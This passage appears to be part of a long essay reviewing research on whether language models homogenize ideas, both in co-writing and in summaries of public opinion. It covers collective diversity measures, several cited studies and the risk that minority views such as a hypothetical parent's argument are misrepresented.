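
### Changes that people catch

Another pair in the DuoSketch study began with two ideas, one for keeping clean on public transport seats and one for finding routes. One partner asked the chatbot to combine them into a single item. It proposed a mat, which kept the seat hygiene, and a wristband, which kept the navigation but protected fingers from buttons and poles instead of keeping people clean on seats. The partner picked the wristband. In the next part of the session, the pair questioned the finger protection and replaced it with a folding clip.

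The model had offered a version that kept the original purpose, but a person chose the other one. The pair later objected to finger protection because it seemed inconvenient and of limited use, not because it wasn't their idea, so they might have kept a more appealing feature. Finger protection is also not clearly more familiar than seat hygiene, so this example shows an idea drifting, but not necessarily toward something more familiar.

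Tukkinen (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Thinking*, describes how her own academic paper, which she drafted with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, drifted from the theme she had chosen. Claude had suggested two themes, and she chose the one about using several tools to test each other's output. When Claude reorganized the draft, the text moved toward the other theme, unequal access to AI tools. She noticed only when she read the whole draft, and then went back to the earlier version. But she was studying this kind of drift and had written down her intended argument beforehand, so she was much more likely to notice than most writers.

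Professional and amateur video makers have similar worries. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them for *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State*, and 11 said they had difficulty finding or developing ideas that avoided conventional patterns. Some feared that a model's common patterns could "pull the original direction off course". Eleven also had trouble with results that drifted from their intentions or needed local repairs, but that count includes technical faults such as abrupt transitions, so not all 11 necessarily lost their ideas.

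These samples are small, and interviews can reveal only the changes people noticed. The interviews show that people sometimes restore or replace what a model changed, but not how often they miss a change.

### One person in a chain of models

A person who can't supervise every turn might still protect an idea by stepping in at the right moment. Li and colleagues tested this with short stories. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each stage, told to make the story as creative as possible. The final data included 333 people and 427 story versions, based on four writing prompts.

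Separate raters gave the all-model stories an average creativity score of 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. But the all-model stories were much more alike. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity between a story and others from the same prompt, was 0.19 for the model chains and 0.53 for the human ones. Two separate model chains produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

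Next, the researchers gave people one role in chains where the model did everything else. The diversity of the final stories depended on the role:

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revised | 0.40 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |

Revising gave the most diversity, partly because no model changed the text after the last revision. But those stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups, at 4.54. Reviewing made almost no difference to diversity, since the model could ignore the advice.

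Having people do the planning came closest to giving both benefits. The diversity of these stories fell by only 0.04 as the model revised them, and stayed well above that of the all-model chains. Stories that people had drafted from a model's plan started out about equally diverse, but their diversity fell more, by 0.076.

The experiment gives only limited evidence that human planning preserved the model's level of creativity. The stories with human plans didn't differ significantly in creativity from either the all-model or the all-human stories. There were only 24 chains with human plans, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. Sampling more randomly or giving each copy a different persona made its stories more diverse, but still less diverse than people's.

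### Models kept more of the story

Li and colleagues found that people removed and transformed story elements much more often than the model did, which goes against the idea that a model gradually removes whatever is unusual in a text. They had another model, Grok 4.6, label what each contributor did to elements such as characters and causes. People removed elements in 14 percent of their actions and transformed them in 8 percent. In the all-model chains, 44 percent of the labelled actions were paraphrases and 10 percent added detail to something already in the story.

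In one human chain, the draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first conscious experience, which fitted the prompt much better. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75, but the first writer might hardly have recognized it. A person with the same freedom to improve Ruth's letter could change her argument more than a model would.

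*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) also found that models mostly elaborated on ideas that people had introduced. People brought in more new material than the models and had more influence on where the story went, but the models made the tone more positive.

These results suggest that the models' stories were alike mainly because the models began with similar ideas, not because they later removed unusual ones. This would also explain why human planning worked. If a model tends to keep the ideas it receives, the story depends heavily on who supplies the first one.

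These results call for caution because everyone in the experiment was trying to be creative, and people who had to preserve a text would presumably change less. The labels also came from a model, which may have missed small changes. Li and colleagues believe that most elements of the human plans survived, but they counted such changes only in the all-human and all-model chains. Ruth's argument is also easier to alter than a story, because one word can change it, while a story can keep its characters and plot through a paraphrase.

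### Deciding first and checking afterwards

The simplest remedy is for Ruth to write her own plan before she opens the chat window. It could be three sentences: schools should stop marking homework, parents' help hides what children haven't learned, and most children could do more. With a plan, she has less need to look for her argument in the model's suggestions, and she can compare the letter with the plan as well as the last draft. The evidence that planning first helps comes from story writing, so the effect of planning on arguments is still a guess.

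She could also ask the model to point out weaknesses instead of fixing them. Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice but don't prove that it helps. If she rejects a suggestion, telling the model so is safer than just deleting the suggestion from the letter.

Software can store such decisions and give them to the model again at later stages. Jin and colleagues built a video tool that does this, saving each decision the creator confirms as a separate item that the creator can edit. Thirty people made one video with this tool and another with a simpler one. For preserving their intentions, they rated the new tool 5.33 out of 7 and the simpler one 3.90. The tools also differed in other ways, so the stored decisions may not explain the whole gain. Some participants saw features return after they had excluded them.

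Another approach is to make the model ask before it changes anything important. The instructions for *CoWriter* (2026), a writing assistant, require it to get the user's approval before changing the thesis or removing key claims. But they also tell it to make "small rewrites, tone smoothing, clarity improvements" without asking and summarize them in one line. If Ruth writes that parents help with homework and the model changes this to "homework burdens parents", it might treat the edit as a clarity improvement. Ruth could still catch the change by comparing the letter with her three sentences.

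## Whether the range of ideas in circulation narrows

Suppose all 300 people who write to Ruth's school board use a model. Each letter might become clearer and better argued, but the board could still receive fewer ideas than before because many of the letters now make the same good point. Collective diversity is the variety across a whole group, so nobody can judge it by reading one letter. A clumsy letter with an argument nobody else thought of may add more to that variety than an excellent letter that repeats a common point.

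Step 5 of the argument is that collective diversity falls. It depends partly on step 3, that different models share much the same default.

### Counting views

Simply counting the views in a pile gives a view that one person holds as much weight as a view that 200 people hold. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and one of their solutions is Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

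Here pᵢ is the share of texts that express view i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, and taking the exponential turns it into an effective number of views. This is the number of equally common views that would be just as diverse. For 100 letters, it works out like this:

| Letters per view | Effective number of views |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 and 25 | 4.00 |
| 70, 10, 10 and 10 | 2.56 |
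| 80, and ten other views with 2 each | 2.61 |
| 99 and 1 | 1.06 |

In the second row, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.94, so the score is exp(0.94), or about 2.56. A pile that scores 4 is twice as diverse as one that scores 2.

The second and third rows have nearly the same score, although one pile contains four views and the other eleven, so it helps to also report the share of the most common view. In the last row, which is like Ruth's situation, the score would fall only from 1.06 to 1 if a model turned the one unusual letter into another complaint about stress. A group's diversity can therefore look stable while its rarest view disappears.

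### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They chose 100 of them and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. For each pair of models, the average embedding similarity between their answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two versions of Qwen, which are hardly independent models, wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

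For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues note that this isn't a matched baseline. It would be a poor baseline because, regardless of who wrote them, two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better comparison than random pairs. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs from a single model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.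 So the models repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of a shared default. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, collected 50 answers from each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, and 6.23 when answers that listed several were included.

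Models from three companies therefore compare time to a river more often than to anything else. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and a group of people might make it just as often. Nobody has collected comparable human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics they tested, so it makes models look more uniform than most topics would.

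### Essays on public debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by language models with essays by people. The 1,487 human essays come from 195 *New York Times* debates, in which invited writers each answered a question in about 350 words, and 61 *Boston Review* forums, which had longer replies. Five models from different companies answered the same questions under several kinds of instructions, producing 23,381 essays.

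A model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. In samples of equal size, an argument counted as unique if it overlapped with no other from the same group in the same debate. In the newspaper debates, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments. In the longer forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent.

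One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced essays in favor of keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, or about cultures that misunderstand one another's habits.

Two features of the study widen the gap. First, the researchers represented each model by one typical argument per debate, so the 3.4 percent measures whether the models' usual answers agree and leaves out any variety in their other answers. Second, the publications had invited the human writers, and editors who set up a debate have good reason to choose people who disagree, so 300 parents writing to a school board would probably repeat one another more than these writers did. Even so, the near-total agreement among five companies' models would be hard to explain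 without a shared default.

The models produced more varied arguments when told to write several essays that differed as much as possible. Between 45 and 82 percent of their main arguments were then unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still covered only about half of people's distinct arguments, and many of its additional arguments matched none that the human writers had made.

Ruth's case depends more on her reasons than on her conclusion, so a smaller result from Kim and colleagues is more relevant to it. Across 16 debates, they compared the supporting points in essays that shared a main argument. In people's essays, 41.0 percent of these points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent in models' essays. The models relied on general principles, while people more often used specific cases. Giving a model each writer's main argument, background and tone in turn helped somewhat,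 and 18.4 percent of its supporting points were then unique. So if Ruth told a model only that she opposed marking homework, it would probably supply the usual reasons.

Training may reinforce this narrowing. Six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, tended to score essays with common arguments higher than essays with unique ones. That fits typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, but some arguments may also be common because they are good.

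### When people use a model's ideas

Models working alone wrote all of these essays, but Step 5 is about people, who bring ideas of their own. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments with people. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that argumentative essays differed less from author to author when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions.

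However, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing AI ideas can increase the diversity of a group's ideas. More than 800 people from over 40 countries saw example ideas and then came up with one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. When many came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas were more diverse, and that diversity grew faster. A small number of ChatGPT examples had neither effect, and neither amount made individual ideas more creative.

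Both results are possible, because a model can add an idea to a group as well as crowd others out. Suppose a group has four equally common ideas about homework, and the model suggests a single idea to everyone. The table shows the effective number of ideas after some people, spread evenly across the group, replace their own idea with the model's:

| People who adopt the model's idea | If it was already one of the four | If it is new to the group |
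|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 percent | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 80 percent | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Diversity can therefore rise even when the model gives everyone the same suggestion, as long as the suggestion is new and most people ignore it. It could rise more if the model gave different people different suggestions. How people use the model probably matters too. Ashkinaze and colleagues had participants read ideas and then produce their own, whereas a writing assistant supplies sentences that people can keep. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the conflicting results.

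Some of the reported gap between people and models may also come from how diversity is measured. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that people express similar ideas in different words, while models describe different ideas in similar words. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of 0.37. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, because both mentioned sensors and an app. A study that relies on embeddings can therefore overstate how varied people's ideas are and understate the variety of models' ideas.

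Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas for fitness products by their content. They argue that a group of people produces varied ideas because each person has only a small part of human knowledge, while a model draws on everyone's knowledge at once and returns to the same central part of it. To imitate people's limited knowledge, they gave the model the persona of an ordinary person in each session, such as a student who loves Zumba. They also had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different from one another, and then expand them. With both changes, the model's ideas were more diverse than people's. A company looking for products could use this method, but it doesn't help someone who just asks a chatbot for an idea.

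### Newer models and web search

The strongest evidence against a steady narrowing comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, wording the request 200 different ways for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of each model's claims on each topic.

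A larger sample turns up more rare claims, so sample size affects any comparison between models. Taking the same number of claims from each model doesn't make the comparison fair, because that number might cover nearly all of a repetitive model's claims but only some of a varied model's. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that appeared only once or twice, and cut the samples down to the same level of completeness.

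Newer versions generally produced more diverse claims than older ones in all four model families except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. The claims on up to 40 pages from a Google search scored 3,110, about 19 percent more, and the researchers consider this a low estimate for web search. Letting the models read search results before they answered raised their average from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones.

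These numbers count claims rather than viewpoints, so an essay that lists many dates adds more than one that explains an unusual position. The method also doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model that invents facts can score well, which might partly explain why small models did. The comparison also assumes a very thorough reader, since few people read 40 web pages about democracy or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways.

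The trend still counts against one version of the worry, that models are bound to become more uniform as companies develop them. It is consistent with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who looked at the main argument a model makes. A model could mention hundreds of facts about homework and still argue every time that homework causes stress.

### From experiments to a whole society

Researchers can assign people to use a model for every text in an experiment, but in ordinary life people use one for only some texts. Ruth's neighbours also talk to one another, read the news and watch their own children do homework. If only a quarter of them adopted an idea that was already common, the effective number in the earlier example would fall from 4 to about 3.7.

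Some convergence is also useful. If 300 letters contain different wrong figures for how much homework children get, and a model corrects them all, the board will be better informed even though the letters contain fewer different claims. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, mostly warn about uniformity, but they grant that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. They also mention that a standard style can protect people from prejudice against their dialect.

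Some researchers worry about a narrower range of ideas because groups often solve problems better when their members reason differently. They cite research in which such groups did better than groups of the most able individuals. A school board, for example, might benefit from receiving one letter that treats homework as a cause of stress and another that treats it as a way to measure learning.

Sourati and colleagues distinguish variety in language, in perspective and in reasoning, and the evidence for each is different. Research they review found that polishing texts with models makes it harder to infer the author's age, gender or politics from the writing. This reduces variety in language, but can leave every argument intact. They also report a lack of long-term studies of how people's thinking changes.

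Published writing offers a longer record, at least for style. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Style changed a lot after language models became available. A program could usually tell papers published in 2024 to 2026 apart from those of the previous three years using only grammatical words such as "of" and "this", so new topics don't explain the change.

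The researchers conclude that the writing didn't become more uniform, mainly because vocabulary grew more varied. One measure of this variety rose by 18.9 percent between the same two periods. But it measures the variety of words within each paper, so it would also rise if every author adopted the same larger vocabulary and the papers became more alike.

Shared phrasing is a more direct test, and its results are mixed. From 2009 to 2020, an average of 0.39 percent of the distinct four-word sequences in a sample of papers appeared in more than one paper. The figure was between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. The rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT, and it ended when use was probably highest. This doesn't look like a steady effect of language models, and the figures don't measure whether the papers' ideas became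 more alike.

A mathematical model shows why a shared style need not become a single style. In Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, each author has a preferred style r, the language model has a style q, and λ is the pressure to conform to the language model. After repeated use, the author's style settles at

(1 − λ) × r + λ × q

When λ is 0.3, two authors who use the same language model keep 70 percent of the difference between their preferred styles. This is the one-step model with w = 1 − λ, and it resembles the case where Ruth checks each draft against her original view. Retraining the language model on the authors' texts changes the common style but doesn't bring authors who conform equally any closer.

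The differences disappear only if authors conform completely or have no lasting preferences to return to. But authors may conform more than is good for the group, because each one benefits from sounding clear and professional, while the benefit of an unusual voice goes partly to other people. Thejaswi and colleagues apply this reasoning only to style, but it could hold for arguments too. If a familiar argument makes Ruth's letter more likely to persuade the board, she has a reason to use it, and the board loses the only letter about marking.

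The largest study of ideas so far covers science. According to Deng and colleagues, Hao and others analyzed more than 41 million research papers and found in 2026 that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics that science as a whole explored. This finding comes closer to step 5 than the CHI study does, but it concerns the topics scientists choose and doesn't show that models changed scientists' ideas by restating them.

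### Peterson's argument about knowledge collapse

Peterson (2025) called a long-term version of step 5 "knowledge collapse". *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) describes it as a gradual narrowing of the information available to people, over time or from one generation of technology to the next. This can happen even if nothing is deleted. A chatbot's answer is easier to get than a library book, so people stop looking elsewhere and become less likely to meet ideas that the chatbot leaves out. Their own writing then draws on a narrower range of ideas, and other people and later models learn from that writing.

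Unlike model collapse, knowledge collapse could happen even if no model were ever retrained, as long as people relied on a narrow source.

The argument works only if models offer a narrower range of ideas than the sources they replace. Wright and colleagues found that they did when compared with web search, though the gap has been shrinking. People also have to use models instead of those sources, not in addition to them. For a parent who would never have gone to a library, a chatbot widens the range. Finally, people must have too little reason to look for what is missing. That seems plausible for rare ideas, since a reader who has never heard of an argument doesn't know to ask for it. But people who need an unusual idea, such as scientists with an unsolved problem, will keep looking after the easy answer fails.

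The loss also has to persist. If the letters remain in the school's files, someone can read them later and find Ruth's argument again. The argument is harder to recover if people stop writing such letters or if the remaining sources fill up with text from models. Wright and colleagues found that models gave more diverse answers after reading search results, but they warn that this benefit could vanish if most of the pages the models find were written by other models.

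Peterson also proposed a minimum standard, which Wright and colleagues use in part of their study. Under this standard, any item relevant to a task should have at least some chance of appearing in a model's output. The standard is weak, because a model that mentioned Ruth's argument in one of every 10,000 answers about homework would meet it, even though almost none of its users would see the argument.

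None of the studies here follows the whole process, from narrower answers to narrower reading to a lasting loss of ideas. Knowledge collapse is a coherent account of what could happen, and some of its parts have good evidence.

### Several models instead of one

If ideas narrow because everyone uses the same model, an obvious remedy is to use several. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this for models that learn from one another's text. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its portion and generated new text. The researchers then mixed the new text, divided it equally among the copies and trained them again, for ten rounds.

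They scored the copies by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on original Wikipedia text held out from training. At first a single model did best, because it had all the data. But it got worse quickly as it was retrained on its own output, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the groups of four had the best scores. With a larger version of one model, groups of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round helped the single model most, but groups still did better over many rounds.

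Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own, but can learn from what other models have picked up elsewhere. They measured how well small models predict Wikipedia, not the range of ideas that people encounter. Their models had also trained on separate portions of text, whereas commercial models probably share much of their training data. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models adds little variety when their training overlaps.

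The debate essays suggest that using several models helps, though least with arguments that only one person makes, like Ruth's. When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays, single models covered 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments in the newspaper debates, and all five together covered 73.9 percent. Together they covered 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person had made.

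Models built for a particular subject might differ more from one another. Peter and colleagues compared general models with one trained to answer questions about climate change, and concluded that specialized models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

The school board could also have five models summarize Ruth's letter and compare the results. If each model had a 30 percent chance of misreading the letter and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only about 0.2 percent of the time. If they misread it for the same reason, such as a shared tendency to associate criticism of homework with stress, all five could be wrong nearly 30 percent of the time. The clerk should therefore read the letter when the summaries disagree, but can't conclude from five matching summaries that Ruth was complaining about stress.

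## Whether minority values are represented faithfully

Suppose the school board in Ruth's town asks residents about homework, and a model condenses their 1,000 replies into a ten-point digest. Thirty people agree with Ruth that schools should stop marking homework because parents' help hides what children haven't learned. Step 6 of the argument is that the digest will misreport the views of people like them. To test this, we need to know who counts as a minority and how much space a fair digest would give their views.

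### Who counts as a minority

Ruth's group is a minority because it has only 30 members. An opinion can also be unusual in its content. For example, a grandmother might defend homework because it is the only time her grandchildren speak Welsh with her. Other people feel that most of the country disagrees with them, though they may be wrong.

The people who think their opinion differs from the majority's and the people whose replies are most unusual overlap surprisingly little. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. A program then used embeddings to find the replies that were least like others of the same kind. On both questions, fewer than 10 percent of the people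 in at least one of the two groups were in both.

One person who wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race didn't feel like part of a minority, though hardly anyone else said this. Another, who wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs without more data, felt alone even though many others had said much the same.

A program that searches for unusual text will miss many people who feel unheard. Asking people whether they feel unheard could miss Ruth, who may have spent her career among teachers who agree with her. Counting how many people hold each view avoids both problems, but only if the model reads the letters correctly. If it reads all 30 letters as complaints about stress, it will count no one who holds Ruth's view.

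### Leaving a view out or changing its terms

Suppose 20 families write to the school board that their children can't do homework on Saturdays because God commands them to rest on the Sabbath. A language model's summary of the letters could omit this or report that the families want "a healthier balance between school and leisure", a mainstream framing they would reject. The board might then halve Saturday homework, which would improve the balance but still leave the children with work on the Sabbath.

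The change of terms is harder to notice than the omission, because the families seem to be in the digest. It can also do more harm. Omitting Ruth leaves her view out, but listing her among the complaints about stress counts her in favour of a change she opposes. A clerk can find an omission by looking for the view in the digest, but to find a change of terms, someone has to ask the people who hold the view whether they accept the description.

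A model's suggestions can also change how people express their values as they write. In a 2025 experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had people from India and the United States write about cultural topics with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles and affected its content as well as its style. India has more people than any other country, so even a large group can be far from a model's default.

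### Rival standards of fairness

Strict proportion would give Ruth's group 3 percent of the ten-point digest, or 0.3 of a point. A digest can't include a fraction of a point, so someone has to decide whether to round it down. Suppose 700 of the other writers complain about stress and 270 about lost family time. The table shows how four standards would divide the ten points.

| Standard | Stress (700 people) | Family time (270) | Marking (30) |
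|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportion, rounded | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| One point for each view, the rest by proportion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal space for each view | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Majority statement | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In election theory, justified representation is a weaker version of proportional representation. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies it to choosing a few opinions from several hundred after participants have voted on one another's opinions. If n people vote to fill k places on the final list, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same opinion, at least one must approve of something on the list.

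With 1,000 people and ten places, a group needs 100 members to qualify. Ruth's group would have no guarantee until the list had 34 places. Even a group of exactly 100 is guaranteed very little, because the list can satisfy the rule even if 99 of them approve of nothing on it. Hafid and colleagues therefore also test a balanced version, which assigns everyone to one of the chosen opinions in groups of nearly equal size.

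Researchers compared several rules for choosing a list of opinions from those Americans held about protests. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the opinions with the most approvals left about as many people, or more, without any opinion they approved of as choosing at random. A rule that favours opinions with support in every political group did better. The rules based on justified representation usually did best when the list had only two or three places. Choosing for variety sometimes did better on longer lists, but it doesn't guarantee representation to any group, however large.

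In the main data, each participant had voted on only a few opinions, and a model estimated the missing votes. These estimates could be least reliable for unusual opinions. But the findings also held in a second dataset with no missing votes, from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK.

Only 30 people thought of Ruth's argument, but if the board showed it to the other writers and let them vote, 200 of them might agree with it. Her view would then qualify for protection on a list of ten, which it wouldn't if the board only counted letters.

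*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses a measure that gives every faction equal weight. A statement covers a faction if the members' average rating of how well it represents them is at least 3.75 out of 5. Suppose a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, and a statement covers only the two largest. Those two contain nine of the 13 lawmakers, but the statement covers only half of the factions.

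By this measure, model-written statements for Swiss political parties often covered more of a party's factions than its own press release did, mainly on the left and in the centre. But the ratings came from model agents built from lawmakers' speeches and votes, so we don't know whether the real lawmakers would feel represented. A press release also has a different purpose, since a party may want to hide its disagreements. And the measure depends on how a program divides a party into factions. If it puts Ruth's group with the other critics of homework, a statement about stress can count as covering the whole faction.

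The same dissertation also examines consensus statements that models wrote for small groups in the UK, after the groups had answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the country. Gudiño-Rosero checked whether each statement took the same position as the group's majority, so a statement could be correct even if it ignored a lone dissenter.

A majority statement is fair if its readers know that it represents only the majority. It suits a board that has to announce a decision, but a board that is still gathering reasons needs something closer to a guaranteed mention of each view, with the number of people who hold it. A ten-point digest can't fully meet that standard if 60 of the 1,000 replies each make a point that nobody else made. The digest would have to state that it leaves out 60 points and show where the board can read them.

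### How large the gap is

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of summaries. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and had five models summarize samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged one of the summaries, partly on how well it represented what they had written. The researchers trained a small judge model on 3,600 of these judgments and tested it on the other 900. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

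The researchers had the models summarize the 1,000 opinions about tariffs and the 1,000 about AI. With every model, people who saw themselves as a minority received lower scores for representation than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. Opinions with unusual content also scored lower with most models, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly formed groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

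These gaps look small partly because of the scale. Human raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and one point on their scale equals 0.125 on the judge's. The gaps range from about a sixth of a point to nearly two thirds of a point on the human scale. The largest is also slightly bigger than the 0.072 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, though this comparison is rough because the overall score also covers qualities such as neutrality.

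Giving the models more opinions didn't solve the coverage problem. Their average scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

The main weakness is the judge, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's. That is much better than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 but still leaves a lot of error. Random errors would tend to hide a gap between groups, but a consistent error could create one, for instance if the judge often fails to recognize an unusual opinion after a summary has reworded it. The people who felt like a minority also tended to write less clearly and confidently, and the judge may give low scores when the writer's opinion is vague, whatever the summary contains. The researchers could check this by asking the 2,000 writers to rate the summaries themselves.

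A gap also isn't automatically unfair. If space is strictly proportional to the number of people who hold a view, a minority view should get less of it, and the people who hold that view will see less of their opinion in the summary. The score doesn't show whether a summary left an opinion out or changed its terms. The study gives good evidence that models represent minority opinions less well, but it can't show how often a summary replaces the argument of someone like Ruth with another person's.

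### What models write on the public's behalf

Officials may also ask a model what the public would think before anyone has written in. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, tested this with public comments on rules proposed by US government agencies. They collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies. These comments can shape the rules. When agencies changed or added a provision, they took wording directly from 11 to 26 percent of the comments the researchers had matched to it.

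For each of 558 proposals, the researchers asked models how the rule should change and compared the answers with the real comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. The table shows how the claims of one model, GPT-5 mini, differed from people's.

| Share of claims that | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Concern procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Appeal to values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
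| Draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The models also spread their comments more widely, covering 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, while people covered 46 percent and concentrated on a few of those. A union worried about one dangerous machine, for example, would focus on that machine.

Labor unions fared worst with most of the models. About three quarters of their claims were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. When Llama 3.3 70B and a union addressed the same point, the model agreed with the union 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for government commenters. Other commenters often disagreed with the unions too, but less than the models did.

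Telling a model to write as a union member, a company or another kind of commenter didn't close the gap. With seven such personas, most models covered more of the real claims, but mainly because they wrote three to six times as many claims. The share of their claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 percentage points.

In this experiment, the models generated a group's views rather than summarizing them. They had the proposed rule but not the comments they were supposed to match. Their answers therefore show the models' defaults, but not how far a summary would move toward those defaults. A model that would never generate the story of a father doing his son's fractions might still keep it when summarizing Ruth's letter.

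If summaries drift toward the default, they should lose personal experience and outright opposition and gain suggestions about procedure. Spangher and colleagues have published their data, so someone could test this by having models summarize the real comments and counting how much of the experience and opposition remains.

The result is more directly worrying for a school board that uses a model instead of holding a consultation, because the board would learn about the timetable for a new homework policy but very little about anyone's children.

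### Collecting positions before writing

Some researchers try to protect minority views by combining opinions in a separate step before writing the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) first uses a model to turn each film review into a list of positive or negative opinions on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A fixed formula then combines the lists and settles any disagreements before a language model writes the summary.

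This helped weak models a lot. Llama 3B scored 1.45 out of 10 for covering the reviewers' opinions when it combined the reviews itself, and 6.89 with the formula. A larger Llama model rose from 3.84 to 7.21. But Qwen3 14B, which was already good at the task, went from 7.17 to 7.13. Another model did the scoring, although the researchers also looked through the summaries of 50 films and saw similar patterns. The method mostly makes up for a weak model, so a board with a strong one might gain little.

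The formula also has a built-in fairness standard, because it selects the overall verdict with the smallest total disagreement across all the reviews. Suppose 970 reviewers dislike the plot and 30 like it. "Bad" conflicts with 30 reviews and "good" with 970, so the formula selects "bad", which doesn't reflect the 30 favorable reviews. If we instead minimized the largest disagreement with any one reviewer, the two verdicts would tie. Averaging them would give "mixed", which exaggerates the support for the plot.

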